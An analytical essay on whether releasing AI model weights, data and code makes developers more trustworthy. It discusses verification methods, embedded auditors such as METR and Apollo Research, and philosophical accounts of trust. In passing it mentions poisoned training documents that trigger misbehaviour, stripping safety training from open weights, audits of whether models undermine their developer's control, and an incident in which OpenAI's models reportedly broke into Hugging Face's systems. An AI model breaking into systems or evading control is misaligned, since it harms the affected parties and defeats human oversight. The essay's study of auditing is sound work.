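Several organizations keep checklists of what developers release. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI is pass or fail. To pass, a developer has to release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. The developer does not have to release the data itself.

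A Linux Foundation group developed the Model Openness Framework, which has three grades. An "open model" comes with its architecture, final weights and documentation under open licenses. "Open tooling" also requires the code for training and testing, and "open science" adds the datasets. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands maintain the European Open Source AI Index, which rates 14 features of each model as open, partly open or closed. A developer can therefore get some credit in this index for a vague account of its data, but would get none in the FMTI.

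In August 2026, Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe. Mozilla prints the ten points of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software alongside this result. Those points don't mention training data, because the data requirement comes from the separate AI definition.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 families of fully open models, including Ai2's Olmo and the Swiss Apertus 1.5, although some of the data behind three of them isn't public. The paper calls these models "fully transparent", which here means that their components are available, not that the developer discloses much about itself.

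The way the checklists are built favors open developers. A closed model can't reach even the lowest grade of the Model Openness Framework, because that grade requires the weights. Writer would fail despite coming second in the 2025 FMTI, while Alibaba, which scored far lower, might well pass. A high openness score is therefore not separate evidence that open developers behave better. Zingg and colleagues also found no notable model whose developer released the data or code but not the weights.

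A checklist also records only that a component is public, not whether the developer used it to build the model, which is much harder to check.

### One claim at three levels of access

Suppose a developer says that its model refused 95% of the dangerous requests in a public safety test and was not trained on them. The second claim matters because a model trained on those requests may have learned to refuse them but not similar ones. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders have to investigate for themselves.

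An outsider with access only to the interface can type the first half of a test request and see whether the model completes it word for word. Researchers have extracted training data from closed models this way, as Zingg and colleagues note. As with the Enron emails in TrustLLM's privacy test, an exact completion is strong evidence that the model trained on the text, but a failure to complete it shows little. The outsider could also write new requests of the same kind and compare the model's refusal rates on the new and original requests. A much lower rate on the new ones would raise the suspicion that the model had trained on the originals, but the new requests might also be harder to recognize as dangerous.

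Closed systems also change without much notice. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study in which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% in how well they recognized prime numbers. If the company trains on its users' conversations, submitting test requests may also add them to the next version's training data.

With the weights, the outsider has a copy of the model that stays the same, and she can calculate the probability it assigns to the exact wording of each request. An unusually high probability suggests that the request was in the training data. This method, called membership inference, is weak, partly because plenty of ordinary text is predictable too. According to Zingg and colleagues, it generally works poorly on foundation models, and having the weights makes it only marginally better. It works better on data from fine-tuning, the extra training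 that adjusts a model's behavior, which helps somewhat here because developers teach most refusals at that stage.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's weights don't show which text they came from.

A full release makes the job much simpler, since the outsider can search the training data for the test requests. A match refutes the developer's claim, but finding none only supports it and does not quite prove it, because the data might include a reworded or translated copy that the search misses. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text, and the pages can change or disappear. Developers often generate part of the training data with another model, which may have memorized the test and reproduced something close to it. The developer may also have trained on data it did not publish.

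Outsiders face similar limits with other claims:

| Developer's claim | Interface only | Weights | Weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain task | Can confirm | Can confirm | Can confirm |
| The model will behave the same next month | Can't confirm | Can confirm for a downloaded copy | Can confirm for a downloaded copy |
| Training left out the test requests | Can occasionally refute | Can sometimes refute | Can refute, or confirm for the published data |
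| The developer filtered out personal details | Can occasionally refute | Can occasionally refute | Can confirm that the published code does so |
| Nobody planted a hidden trigger for harmful behavior | Can sometimes refute | Can sometimes refute | Can sometimes refute |
| Staff monitored the model while using it internally | Can't check | Can't check | Can't check |

### Linking published data to published weights

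Advocates of open models often compare them with open-source software, where publication does reduce the need for trust. Programmers publish readable source code, and a compiler turns it into the file that a computer runs. With reproducible builds, anyone can repeat that step in a controlled setting and compare the result bit by bit with the distributed file. If the two match, the program came from the published code.

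Zingg and colleagues argue that outsiders have no practical way to check a developer's claims about a large language model by retraining it. Even Writer's Palmyra X5 cost millions of dollars to train, which few outsiders could pay just to check a claim. A second training run would also almost certainly produce different weights, even if the developer had been honest.

The difference starts with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. For example, a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds the result to 100, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Training involves enormous numbers of additions, which graphics chips split up and perform in parallel, and different chips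 split them differently. Each step of training starts from the result of the last one, so tiny differences can grow.

A dishonest developer could train on a safety test, delete the test from the dataset and publish the rest. An outsider who repeated the training would get different weights, but she would expect that even if the published dataset were complete.

Training data is also much harder to review than code. FineWeb, a public collection of web text that developers use for training, has up to 15 trillion tokens. Reviewers can easily search it for a known question. But a few poisoned documents can be enough to make a model misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase, and these are hard to find if reviewers don't know what to look for. Even if reviewers found them, they would have difficulty showing that the developer had planted them, because a stranger could have posted them on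 a website the developer's crawler visited.

Zingg and colleagues therefore conclude that people who use a fully open model still have to trust its developer significantly. They add that openness can make a model less secure, because anyone with the weights can remove the safety training and developers can't reliably fix a flaw without expensive retraining.

A full release doesn't prove how a developer trained its model, but this matters most when the developer is lying. Training data can easily overlap with tests by accident, because public tests are posted on the same internet that crawlers copy. If an honest developer has collected a safety test without noticing, its published data will contain the test, and outsiders can find it.

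A full release also makes lying riskier, since a former employee or a leaked log could contradict the public record. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this deters developers much when the chance of detection is low. They offer no evidence on how often developers cheat, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their doubt.

### Proving how a developer trained a model

Several research groups are trying to give models something like reproducible builds. In an early approach, proof-of-learning, the developer saves records during training so that others can check parts of the run. Zingg and colleagues consider this approach too fragile to rely on.

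Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, cryptography that lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first locks in its dataset and weights cryptographically and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data. In principle, they could ask whether the data contains the safety test and get an answer that the developer couldn't fake.

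Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. It has to cover every update that training makes to the weights, along with the random choice of data and the running totals that guide the updates, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, report that one proof system needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. The smallest of Ai2's Olmicro models is more than 25 times that size.

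Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) address the rounding problem in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, built software that performs every addition in a fixed order, so that Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors all get the same result. They used it to train Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, in 80,957 steps. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) for every step. An auditor can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and see whether the hashes match. No single auditor could repeat the whole run this way, so the plan is for many people to check different steps until every step is covered.

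This is the closest thing yet to a reproducible build for a language model, but it takes a lot of computation. Training took 48 graphics chips about a month, and the method made it roughly five times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much text as a similar Olmo model, and it scores lower on benchmarks. The audit also covers only the initial training, while most safety training happens later. Gensyn describes its arithmetic software as proprietary, although the project is meant to reduce the need to trust developers.

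Liu and Sharma want to reduce the computation needed for verification and keep the data private. Their software runs alongside training and records fingerprints of the model before and after each update, together with a hash of the data. It links these records in a chain that breaks if anyone alters one. It also repeats a random sample of updates, 1% in their tests, to check that the recorded data caused the recorded change. For a model with two billion parameters, the software lengthened training by at most 19%.

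The result is a certificate that, together with the weights, lets someone check whether a particular text was in the training data. An open-weight developer could therefore let outsiders check its claim about the safety test without publishing its dataset, which such checks have usually required so far.

The certificate has gaps, however. Hashes match exact text, so a reworded copy of the test would probably go undetected. Checking 1% of updates would catch a developer that tampered with 300 of them about 95% of the time, but would miss tampering with a single update about 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma spread their simulated tampering evenly through training, which makes it easier to catch. Their practical version also assumes that a dishonest developer can't crack the disguised program that signs the records.

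Attested training relies on hardware instead. The developer trains the model inside a sealed part of a chip, and the chip signs a report that identifies the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer rather than the developer. Zingg and colleagues report that this works so far only for small models and for fine-tuning. They also argue that the public gets the full benefit only from fully open models, because checking the report requires the data, code and weights.

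*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a simpler approach, in which developers sign statements about their data, code and settings and attach them to one exact model file. The signature shows who made the statement and which file it describes, but not whether the statement is true. This still helps with accountability, because a developer can't later pretend the statement was about a different model.

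All of these methods were tested on models far smaller than the largest ones. Qwen3.5 397B has nearly 200 times as many parameters as the biggest model Liu and Sharma tested.

### What researchers can learn without knowing a model's origins

Researchers can answer many questions about a model without knowing how its developer made it. Michaelov and colleagues ask how open a model must be for scientists to draw reliable conclusions from it, and the answer depends on which conclusion they want to draw.

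One output from a closed model is enough to show that it can do something, such as give working instructions for a weapon. Researchers can also use a closed model to produce solutions that people can check independently, such as mathematical proofs. To measure how often a model does something, or to compare it with another model, they need a fixed version that they can separate from any surrounding filters and hidden instructions, which open weights provide. To explain why a model behaves as it does, they may also need the training data, code or checkpoints.

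With the weights, researchers can also compare the probabilities a model gives to different words, which is more informative than seeing which word it writes first. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead, and compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water". Safety testers can apply the same idea to refusals. A model that refuses a request ten times in a row may still have a small chance of answering it, and testers with the weights can estimate that chance far more precisely than they could by counting replies.

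Zingg and colleagues are more pessimistic mainly because they ask whether users can verify where a model came from, while Michaelov and colleagues ask whether scientists can study it. A scientist who downloads weights of uncertain origin still has a model that others can test again in ten years. Once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat experiments on it, as has already happened with the two versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime number study.

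Both groups are partly right about the safety test claim. Anyone with the weights can confirm that the model refuses 95% of the requests, but may not be able to tell whether it learned to recognize danger or memorized the test. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that unknown overlap between training and test data can seriously distort results, and recommend using models with published data where possible.

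### Private access for auditors

A company can also let selected auditors see what it won't publish. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could satisfy a regulator this way, including by allowing unannounced checks that its service runs the approved model.

Auditors can examine things that released weights and data would not reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, also points out that companies use powerful models internally long before release and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

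Until recently, auditors had limited access and limited freedom to report. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface. OpenAI also provided the model's raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire, and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

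An earlier METR exercise covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions unless the report indicated otherwise. This simple statement helps readers judge a report when they can't see all the evidence.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company relies on auditors because some safety information could help attackers and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

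OpenAI followed in November with a pilot, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that involves Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce, a research non-profit, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception.

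OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of the promise. One protection is that Apollo Research is allowed to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

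An auditor with enough access could settle much of the question about the safety test by searching the training data and publishing only the answer. Neither Apollo Research nor Transluce has announced plans for such a search. An auditor who arrived after training might also be unable to tell whether the data she saw was the data the company had used, a problem that Zingg and colleagues describe. Being present during training would help, as would a certificate like Liu and Sharma's. A closed developer could show her both the certificate and the weights without releasing either.

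A dispute over how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows the benefits and limits of private audits for the public. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read that version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without METR, the public might never have learned about the difference, but outsiders still can't check METR's calculation because they haven't seen the evidence behind it.

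Private access can therefore replace public release for some specific claims if people have good reason to trust the auditor, but it is a poor replacement for research that others need to repeat. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeatable tests and expert evaluators important alongside access. Thousands of researchers can test a downloaded model in ways its developer never considered, while an embedded team has a few people, a fixed period and often an agreed list of questions.

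The company also decides whom to invite and whether to invite them again. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no stake in the company, which removes one conflict of interest but gives them no power over its decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if the findings don't affect what the company decides. An auditor can ask questions and pass judgment, but unless a regulator or court acts on the findings, the main consequence for the company is bad publicity.

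Open-weight developers need auditors too, because weights don't show how a company's staff used its models before release or whether anyone was monitoring them.

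## Whether openness belongs in the definition of trustworthiness

Official frameworks for trustworthy AI generally include transparency, accountability or both, but none of the four compared here requires a developer to release a model's weights. They also don't settle whether letting outsiders check its claims is part of what makes a developer deserve trust, or only helps people find out whether it does.

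### What the official definitions require

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to managing AI risks. Its section on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair. In the accompanying diagram, "accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them.

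NIST defines transparency in almost the same words as TrustLLM, as the information about a system and its outputs that is available to the people interacting with it. NIST says this information should suit each person's role, and that organizations should consider the need to protect proprietary information. A closed developer can therefore qualify as transparent. NIST is now revising the guide that contains this definition.

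The guide says that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but it includes transparency because outsiders have trouble telling whether an opaque system has these faults, especially as it changes over time. That is a reason to want transparency as evidence of the other characteristics, so it is odd that NIST lists it as a characteristic in its own right.

*Trustworthiness* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, instead defines the word as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Verifying something includes measuring it and demonstrating it with objective evidence. Transparency and accountability are two of fifteen example characteristics of trustworthiness, and which ones apply depends on the product and its setting. The definition therefore always requires verifiability, but requires transparency only in some cases.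 One of the document's two definitions of transparency, taken from a 2013 standard, uses the word "openness", but not in connection with releasing a model's parameters.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the EU's expert group on AI, lists seven requirements that a system should meet to count as trustworthy, including transparency and accountability. The transparency requirement is the closest to openness because it covers the data and the business model as well as the system. Under the accountability requirement, auditors should be able to assess the algorithms, data and design process, which they can do without any public release. People should also have a way to seek redress. The group later turned the requirements into a checklist that companies fill in themselves, without an outside check.

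In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI defines "responsible" AI in three layers. The first covers what AI systems should achieve, including transparency, auditability, fairness and privacy. The second covers how organizations control risks, and the third covers governance, including accountability. Stanford HAI's example of transparency is a city that uses AI to decide which inspections to do first. The city publishes a plain description of how the model was trained and keeps the scripts and logs so that its internal auditors can replay the training, but it doesn't have to let anyone download the model.

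Open weights can help a developer meet some of these requirements but aren't enough on their own, as Alibaba's low FMTI score illustrates. A closed developer that gave auditors full access and compensated people harmed by its products could meet many more of the European requirements.

The frameworks also differ on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The European group expects a system to meet all seven requirements. NIST considers trustworthiness only as strong as its weakest characteristic, although it adds that the characteristics rarely all apply at once. Averaging scores fits poorly with NIST's weakest-characteristic principle because excellent documentation could offset dangerous answers.

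### Two test cases

Four positions on the role of transparency lead to different judgments of two imaginary models. The *secret model* gives harmful answers to one in a thousand dangerous requests, but its developer publishes nothing about its data, tests or internal rules. The *documented model* gives harmful answers to 300 in a thousand, but its developer has released the weights, data, code and test results, which accurately report that rate.

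| Position | Role of transparency | Secret model | Documented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | Part of deserving trust | Safe, but its developer doesn't fully deserve trust | Untrustworthy as a chatbot, from an honest developer |
| Evidential | A way to find out who deserves trust | Trustworthy, but outsiders can't be confident of it | Untrustworthy, and the documents prove it |
| Precondition | A limit on the credit for a good safety score | Gets credit only for what outsiders can verify | Gets a low score that counts in full |
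| Separate | A different quality with its own score | Safe and closed | Unsafe and open |

NIST calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable, along with transparent but inaccurate ones. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a secret model whose answers are safe. The fault must lie in what people can know about the model or in how its developer treats them.

### Letting others check as part of deserving trust

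On the constitutive position, transparency is one of the things that trustworthiness consists of. The argument is:

1. A developer deserves trust only if it treats the people who depend on its models fairly.
2. Fair treatment includes letting those people, or someone acting for them, check the claims they depend on.
3. Therefore, a developer that refuses such checks doesn't fully deserve trust, however safe its model is.

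The philosopher Karen Jones offers some support for this in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of an article she published in 2012. She begins with basic trustworthiness, which one person has toward another in a particular area of life. The trustworthy person must be competent in that area and must treat the other person's reliance on them as a compelling reason to come through. Neither condition requires transparency, so a skilled and conscientious doctor has basic trustworthiness even if her patients can't tell her from a quack.

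Jones thinks people usually want more than this. Rich trustworthiness also requires a person to signal reliably what others can count on her for. She must not advertise skills she lacks or hide the ones she has, so she has to know her own limits. Jones argues that trustworthiness without a reliable signal is of no use to people looking for someone to depend on. Saying "trust me" doesn't help, because people who doubt her will doubt that too.

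In *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, Alfano and Huijts extend Jones's idea to technology companies and their regulators. In their account, an organization can signal that it deserves trust by being open about how it reasons, or by having someone people already trust vouch for it. An AI developer can do either without releasing its model weights. Whoever vouches for an organization becomes answerable for its failures. An outside evaluator such as METR can partly fill this role, because its reputation would suffer if it cleared a model that later caused harm.

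Alfano and Huijts also argue that people can reasonably distrust an institution that makes no serious public effort both to be trustworthy and to appear so. The secret model's developer makes no such effort, so people would be justified in distrusting it even though, unknown to them, its model is safe.

By publishing the documented model's 300 harmful answers, its developer correctly signaled that nobody should count on the model to refuse dangerous requests. A translation agency that never receives such requests could still reasonably use it. On Jones's account, the developer may therefore be richly trustworthy about translation, although releasing the model as a public chatbot would be reckless.

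A serious objection is that people need trust most where they can't check. Jones quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defines trust as an estimate of how likely someone is to take a particular action, made before we can monitor that action or regardless of whether we ever can. A friend may deserve trust without letting anyone search her phone, and someone who insisted on searching it would not be trusting her.

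Defenders can reply that friends have years of shared experience with each other, while a company's users have almost none with the company. The company also knows far more than its users do and profits from their reliance on it. When a company asks millions of strangers to depend on its product, refusing every check is part of how it treats them. This reply is convincing about whether a company deserves trust, but much less so about models, which don't decide whether outsiders may check them.

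The reply also doesn't show that the checks have to be public. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on European AI and data protection law, explains that data protection authorities can examine confidential information but must keep it secret, and that their staff remain bound by this duty after they leave. A company that cooperated fully with such an authority would be letting others check its conduct, even if the public saw nothing.

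### Transparency as evidence

The evidential position separates deserving trust from being known to deserve it:

1. A model is trustworthy because of how it behaves, and a company because it is honest, competent and reliable.
2. Publishing information doesn't create any of these qualities, though it can help outsiders find out whether they are present.
3. Therefore, transparency is evidence of trustworthiness and not part of it.

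The three qualities of a trustworthy company come from *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a briefing for the British Academy. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that audits matter to trust only because a good audit can support and reveal trustworthiness. An audit can support trustworthiness because a company that expects one may behave better. But even if an audit causes good conduct, it is not part of that conduct.

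O'Neill also sets a high standard for useful evidence. O'Neill and Bardrick describe transparency as merely putting content in the public domain, where people without much time or knowledge often can't find it, understand it or judge it. O'Neill gives the example of medical consent forms, which doctors and researchers have to give patients and which are so complicated that many patients sign without understanding them. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but a short, honest explanation would have given the patient a better reason to trust the doctor.

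AI disclosures can fail in the same way. IBM's figure for the computing power it used in training may help an engineer, but it doesn't help most chatbot users judge whether to believe a chatbot's answers.

Simplifying the evidence can cause other problems. O'Neill criticizes school rankings that count exam passes because they treat a given grade as meaning the same in every subject. The FMTI relies on a similar assumption when it weights all its indicators equally. A reader who sees only the total also can't tell what a company disclosed.

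On the evidential position, openness is evidence of trustworthiness but not part of it. A model that behaves well is therefore trustworthy even if its developer keeps it secret, though outsiders have little reason to believe so. A model that gives harmful answers is untrustworthy, however much its developer publishes. This matches the common-sense view that documentation doesn't make a harmful answer less harmful.

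Secrecy might be a sign that a developer is untrustworthy. O'Neill points out that untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, because nobody would fall for an obvious fraud. But honest companies also keep secrets, for example to protect themselves from competitors and lawsuits. Suppose five of ten developers have unsafe models, and four of those five keep their test results secret, as do three of the five with safe models. Then 57% of the secretive developers (four of seven) have unsafe models, compared with 50% of all ten. In this example secrecy is only a weak warning, and it would matter even less once outsiders had tested the models.

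Under the evidential position, rankings also risk double counting. Suppose a developer publishes a test in which its model refused 95% of dangerous requests. A ranking could include that result in the model's safety score and then add a transparency point because the developer published it. If publication matters only because it shows how safe the model is, the ranking has counted the same result twice. The documented model's developer would even gain a point for publishing proof that its model is dangerous.

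Some disclosures, such as those about data workers' pay or past security breaches, don't overlap with a safety test. Supporters of the evidential position would still want to score what these disclosures reveal. A company that admits to paying its workers badly should get some credit for honesty, but less credit overall than a company that discloses good pay.

This position doesn't help people choose a model, because they can't act on hidden facts. A hospital gains nothing from the secret model's safety if it can't distinguish that model from a dangerous one made by an equally secretive company. The best reply is that the hospital should treat both models as unproven rather than untrustworthy. If an auditor later clears the safe model, the hospital will have better reasons to use it, but the model itself won't have changed.

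### A limit on the credit for good behavior

The precondition position is a rule about how to use behavioral scores:

1. A ranking should give a model credit for good behavior only as far as people independent of its developer can verify it.
2. They can't verify it without some access to the model, the tests or the developer's records.
3. Therefore, a lack of transparency should limit the credit for a good safety score, but transparency should earn no credit by itself.

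Bernie Madoff's fraud, which O'Neill uses as an example of misplaced trust, shows why the first premise is attractive. Madoff took billions of dollars from his clients and got away with it for almost two decades. His clients treated his excellent reported results as a good record when they should have treated them as claims that nobody had properly checked.

The secret model still earns partial credit for safety under this rule, despite its developer's silence, because outsiders can test it through the company's service. Its refusals on the day of the test count, but claims about its training or future behavior don't, and neither do results from private tests that nobody else has seen.

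The documented model gets a low score, and there is no reason to doubt that score because anyone can repeat the test. Under the precondition position, documentation can't raise the score, which avoids double counting and means a developer gets no credit for describing a dangerous product well.

Open weights matter more directly on the precondition position than on the constitutive or evidential positions, because they let a second tester check the first tester's work. But some claims, such as those about internal use, need an auditor inside the company instead. On this position, the right kind of access is therefore whichever lets people check a given claim.

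The rule needs an exception for bad results, because one harmful answer proves that a model can give it, whatever the developer is hiding. Good results need more verification because they are supposed to show how the model will behave in untested cases. Without this exception, a secretive developer could ask rankers to discount its model's failures as well as its successes.

Choosing the standard of verification is harder. If a ranking required proof of how a developer trained its model, no large model would qualify, because outsiders can't prove this even for fully open ones. A very low standard would give closed developers credit for almost anything. The position is defensible only because verification comes in degrees and a ranking can match the standard to a specific claim. O'Neill similarly observes that in everyday life people rarely need to know whether someone is trustworthy in general,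 but need to know something specific, such as whether a driver will pay for the damage to their car.

A ranking that counted only claims someone had already checked would also unfairly deny credit to an honest startup that offered auditors access but found that none had time to visit. The ISO/IEC wording suggests a solution, since it requires that a claim be verifiable, and a developer can make its claims verifiable by offering access.

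### A separate score for openness

The fourth position keeps openness out of trustworthiness scores but still reports it:

1. How a model behaves and how much its developer reveals are different facts, and neither makes up for the other.
2. People can reasonably disagree about how much each one matters, partly because transparency has costs.
3. Therefore, a ranking should report the two separately and let readers decide how to weigh them.

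Stanford HAI does roughly this, reporting the FMTI and the Artificial Analysis Openness Index in a section on transparency and the safety benchmarks in another, without combining them. It also describes research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy, and concludes that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs. A single total would hide a choice about how to weigh these qualities against each other, and nobody knows how to justify that choice.

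The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the strongest reasons for the second premise in *Transparency is Surveillance*, which starts from O'Neill's criticism that transparency encourages deception. Experts often have reasons that the public would misunderstand, so when they have to explain themselves publicly, they invent more acceptable ones. Nguyen thinks the result can be worse when experts can't or won't deceive, because they may then act only on reasons the public can follow and stop using the expertise that made them worth consulting.

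An experienced safety tester might sense that something is wrong with a new model before she can point to a failed test. If her company had to justify every delay publicly, managers might release the model because they couldn't explain her suspicion to outsiders. The company would look more accountable while making worse decisions.

According to the University of Toronto's *Transparency is surveillance*, an announcement of a talk Nguyen gave, he accepts that transparency roots out corruption and thinks that people need both transparency and trust, although the two conflict. Secrecy would protect a tester whose good judgment led to a suspicious delay, but it would also protect a manager who approved a suspicious release to earn a bonus.

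His argument is about experts who have to make their reasoning public, so it applies better to some kinds of disclosure than to others. A rule that companies explain each release decision might require this of experts, but publishing weights, or the amount of electricity used in training, doesn't force anyone to defend a judgment. The main drawbacks of releasing weights are different, and include letting other people remove a model's safety training. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* makes a related point about science. It distinguishes several senses of transparency that can backfire in different ways, and warns that talking about transparency in general hides the trade-offs. A single openness score that combined weights, data and company records could also hide these trade-offs.

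If openness is reported separately, the secret model is listed as safe and closed, the documented model as unsafe and open, and neither is ranked as more trustworthy. Critics can fairly say that this avoids the question. A ranking that calls its behavioral score "trustworthiness" and puts openness in a second column effectively excludes openness from trustworthiness. TrustLLM's scores do this, even though its definition of trustworthiness includes transparency.

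The best response is to label the columns "behavioral safety" and "openness" and not use "trustworthiness" for either. A hospital could then set a minimum for each and reject the two imaginary models. This works well as long as some available model meets both minimums. If none does, the hospital has to decide which failing is worse, and keeping the two measures separate doesn't help it decide.

### Trusting a model and trusting its maker

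Some of the disagreement comes from people using "trustworthy" for both products and companies. ISO/IEC explicitly allows both uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, philosophers mainly study trust between people, although some also write about trust in institutions and governments.

Jones reserves "trust" for those who can recognize that someone is counting on them and respond to it, and uses "reliance" for everything else. People rely on rivers and can make them safer with canals and embankments, but a river can't recognize that anyone is counting on it. A company's staff clearly can, but it is an open question whether a language model can do more than track what its user expects. Calling a model "trustworthy" may therefore mean only that people can safely rely on it.

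This makes the constitutive position much more plausible for companies than for models. A company chooses whether to let people check its claims, and that choice affects whether it deserves their trust. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers, so openness can't make the model itself more reliable, and the evidential and precondition positions fit models better.

Releasing a model's weights reduces how much users need to trust its developer. Someone who runs a downloaded copy depends on the developer much less than someone who uses a closed service, which the company can change at any time. But releasing weights doesn't show that the developer is honest or competent, and a trustworthiness score can easily misrepresent it as if it did.

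Accountability raises a different problem. Jones argues that fear and self-interest can't make someone trustworthy, because a person with those motives is responding to the punishment or the profit. In her example, from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, a merchant and an army officer both profit from using army money. When the officer loses his posting, the merchant keeps the money and denies they ever had an arrangement.

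A company that publishes safety tests only because business customers insist or a regulator would otherwise fine it may resemble that merchant. Its good conduct could end when the pressure does. On Jones's account, strong accountability would make such a company reliable for the time being but not trustworthy.

O'Neill is less interested in motives here. She counts it as a success when accountability gives institutions an incentive to act in a trustworthy way, for instance because a bad audit would cost them money. Her approach is more practical for the public. Outsiders can hardly know a large company's motives, which may change with its managers, but they can find out whether a regulator can fine it. A ranking that includes accountability should therefore present it as a reason to rely on a company, not as a measure of its character.

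### Different users and different evidence

Jones defines trustworthiness as relative to a particular person and a particular area, so a bank, a parent and a researcher can all use her definition even though they want different things from a language model. For example, a developer might be trustworthy toward a bank that wants help with contracts but not toward a parent who wants a safe homework helper.

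The ISO/IEC definition refers to stakeholders' expectations, which allows for differences between users. But people who have never heard of whistleblower protection won't expect a developer to offer it, and a poor product can meet low expectations. A definition based on what people have good reason to expect would avoid both problems, though somebody would have to decide which expectations are reasonable.

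Most of the variation between users can be handled by giving them different evidence. *Information flow*, part of an AI accountability report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, says developers can publish disclosures or other people can get information through access to a system, with protections for intellectual property, privacy and security. NTIA recommends a mix of the two. A parent would probably benefit most from a short published summary of what the model does with dangerous questions. A researcher might need the weights, and a regulator might need confidential records.

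This arrangement leaves parents depending on other people's judgment. Zeynep Pamuk's *Beyond transparency* makes a related argument about government algorithms, that transparency about them can leave the public dependent on experts. It proposes explanations that help people scrutinize those in power and work out who is responsible. O'Neill also warns against giving audits only to professionals while everyone else gets public relations. The summary for parents can be simpler than the evidence for researchers, but it has to be equally honest, and someone independent should be able to check that the two agree.

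Users also need evidence about the particular developer they are considering. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Those figures don't help a patient decide whether to believe her own doctor. An average for "open developers" has the same limitation. IBM's FMTI score is far above Alibaba's, so a bank considering Alibaba's model would learn very little from the average.

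Tailoring a ranking to its users also lets developers manipulate it. The secret model's developer could call its model the best choice for people who care only about safe answers, and the documented model's developer could call its own the best for researchers. Both claims might be true, but a company that picks its audience after seeing the results can nearly always find one that puts it first. Whoever produces the ranking should therefore choose the users and the purpose before scoring any developer.

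## How adding transparency and accountability changes a ranking

Including disclosure in a ranking can move an open-weight developer above a closed developer that behaves better only if the open-weight developer discloses more. In the 2025 transparency index, IBM discloses far more than any closed developer, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclose less than Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding transparency to a behavioral ranking therefore helps IBM and tends to push the best-known open-weight developers further behind.

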